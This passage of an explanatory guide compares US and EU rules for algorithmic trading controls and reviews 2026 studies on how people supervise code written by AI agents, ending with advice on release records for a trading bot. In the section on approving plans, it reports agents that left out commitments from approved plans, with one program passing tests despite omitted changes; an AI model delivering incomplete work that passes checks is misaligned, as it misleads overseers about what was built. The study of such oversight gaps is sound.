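The US market access rule applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to a market. The EU rules apply to investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, sets out the details of the EU rules.

| Subject | US market access rule | EU rules |
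|---|---|---|
| Testing and release | Firms must regularly review their controls. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate controls over new code. | Firms must test outside the live system, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise each release or substantial update. |
| Limits | Automatic controls must block orders above credit or capital limits, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. | Firms must set limits before release. They must block extreme prices, oversized orders and excessive messages, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions. |
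| Stopping | The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. | Firms must be able to cancel any or all open orders immediately. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. |
| Responsibility | The chief executive must certify the controls every year. | The firm remains fully responsible for software it buys or outsources. It must record who made and who approved each material change. |

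The EU rules also require a yearly test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Before release, they require limits on orders, positions, and the number of instruments and trading venues, much like the small live stage above.

The US rule requires brokers to keep their risk controls under their "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010). *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, criticises firms that relied on vendors' tools without understanding them or let a trading venue set their limits. A broker that let an agent write and adjust its limits without understanding the result could have a similar problem.

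An individual who runs a bot through a broker benefits from the broker's limits, but the broker may set them far above what that person can afford to lose, so the bot still needs its own gateway.

### Where the rules do not mention AI authorship

Neither the market access rule nor RTS 6 has separate requirements for code written by AI, so a firm has the same duties whether an employee or an agent wrote the code. In the EU, the firm must record "the person that has made the change", but RTS 6 does not specify whom to name when an agent made it. A sensible record would name the person who assigned the work, and include the model, its version and the instruction.

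In February 2026, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing on algorithmic trading for national supervisors. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the briefing as non-binding but a clear statement of what supervisors expect. Firms that use AI in trading should cover its effects in their yearly self-assessment, and their algorithms should be explainable. These points concern AI that helps make trading decisions, not AI that writes ordinary code. The briefing also treats automatic blocks as mandatory, so a warning to the trader alone is not enough. CMS adds that UK firms operate under similar underlying rules.

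US banks also have guidance on "models", meaning calculations such as estimates of the chance that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026, replacing the 2011 guidance. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank can't be criticised merely for departing from it. It recommends testing, continued monitoring and critical review by independent experts with enough influence to get changes made.

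The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as rule-based software that involves no statistical, economic or financial theory. It does not address who writes a model's code. It could therefore cover a default model written by an agent, but it would not cover the agent or a simple payment function such as `charge_customer`. Banks are still expected to choose suitable controls for tools the guidance does not cover.

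### Reviewers with too much to read

These rules depend on people who can review and approve changes, but agents produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. It reached that goal ten months later, when about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored.

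The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

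Nearly all the decline in human review was in reviews with comments, which are the most likely to show that somebody thought about the code. A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read the code carefully, but the approval alone doesn't show it.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But reversals are a weak measure for financial software, because nobody reverses a change that loses a little money if the loss goes unnoticed. The study by He and colleagues also covered only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

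*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI received a formal review from someone other than their author. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors caused much of it.

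AI reviewers help, but the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) doesn't show that they eliminate the difficulties caused by the extra volume. In the survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but 89% also checked whether AI comments were valid. Only 13% used it to decide which pull requests deserved their attention.

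### Approving plans before the code exists

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working with agents and divided their supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing code by hand and updating reusable instructions. In online discussions, they found that some developers saved effort by concentrating on the plan up front, having other agents supervise and turning repeated advice into permanent instructions.

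A plan is much shorter than the code, but people may still approve it without reading it properly. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans or limited the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmation requests had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter".

Felder and colleagues then built a tool that lists a plan's assumptions, decisions and acceptance tests separately, so that a developer can comment on each one. Sixteen developers used it for one feature of a bookmark manager and an ordinary planning mode for another. They made 20 requests about tests and evidence with the tool and 6 without it, and 15 requests about the program's behaviour with the tool and 7 without it. Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18 minutes with the tool and 8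 minutes without it.

Agents then built all 32 approved plans, and every program passed the study's tests. But the agents failed to keep nine of the 51 commitments that the developers had added to the plans. They kept 31 of the 33 made with the tool and 11 of the 18 made without it, although the two sets differed in kind. One program passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes.

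After using the tool, developers were also more willing to let the agent proceed, although they did no better on a short test of understanding. A better plan display can therefore increase developers' confidence more than their understanding, and someone still has to compare the finished program with the plan.

### Reading every line or reviewing plans, tests and limits

Developers disagree about whether to spend their limited attention on the plan or the code. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line, while another read the plan and then barely reviewed the code.

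People who read every line can notice what the plans and tests left out, and they are better prepared to repair the code during an emergency.

The main argument against having people read every line is the time it takes. The agent-built DocAble system had 540,000 lines of product code. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 1,800 hours, or 45 working weeks, to read it once. A company that requires people to read every line without giving them that time may only get more silent approvals. Reading every line would also miss some problems. Reading Knight's new code would not have revealed that the technician had missed a server. An automatic limit would have contained the loss whatever its cause.

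None of these studies compared the losses from each approach. Until one does, it makes sense to base how closely a person reviews each part of the code on the harm it can do. For the trading bot, a person should read every line of the gateway, the code that sends orders and the scripts that release new versions. These parts should be small and change rarely. For the trading strategy and the display, the person can review the plan, the tests and the trial results, because the gateway limits the losses from a mistake in either.

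### The person who approves the release

One named person should make the final decision on release, with the authority to refuse and enough time to examine the evidence. A signature alone adds little assurance. In March 2012, for example, Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate for its controls without noticing that it confirmed only that "processes" existed, not that the controls met the rule.

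For each stage of the bot's release, the record should contain:

- the exact version of the code and the gateway's limits
- the tests that passed and anything nobody tested
- the criteria for moving on and for withdrawing the bot
- the person who approved the stage, and the person who can use the off switch while the bot is trading

Before the first £100 trade, the second person should use the simulator to practise stopping the bot, cancelling its open orders and checking the remaining holdings against the broker's records.
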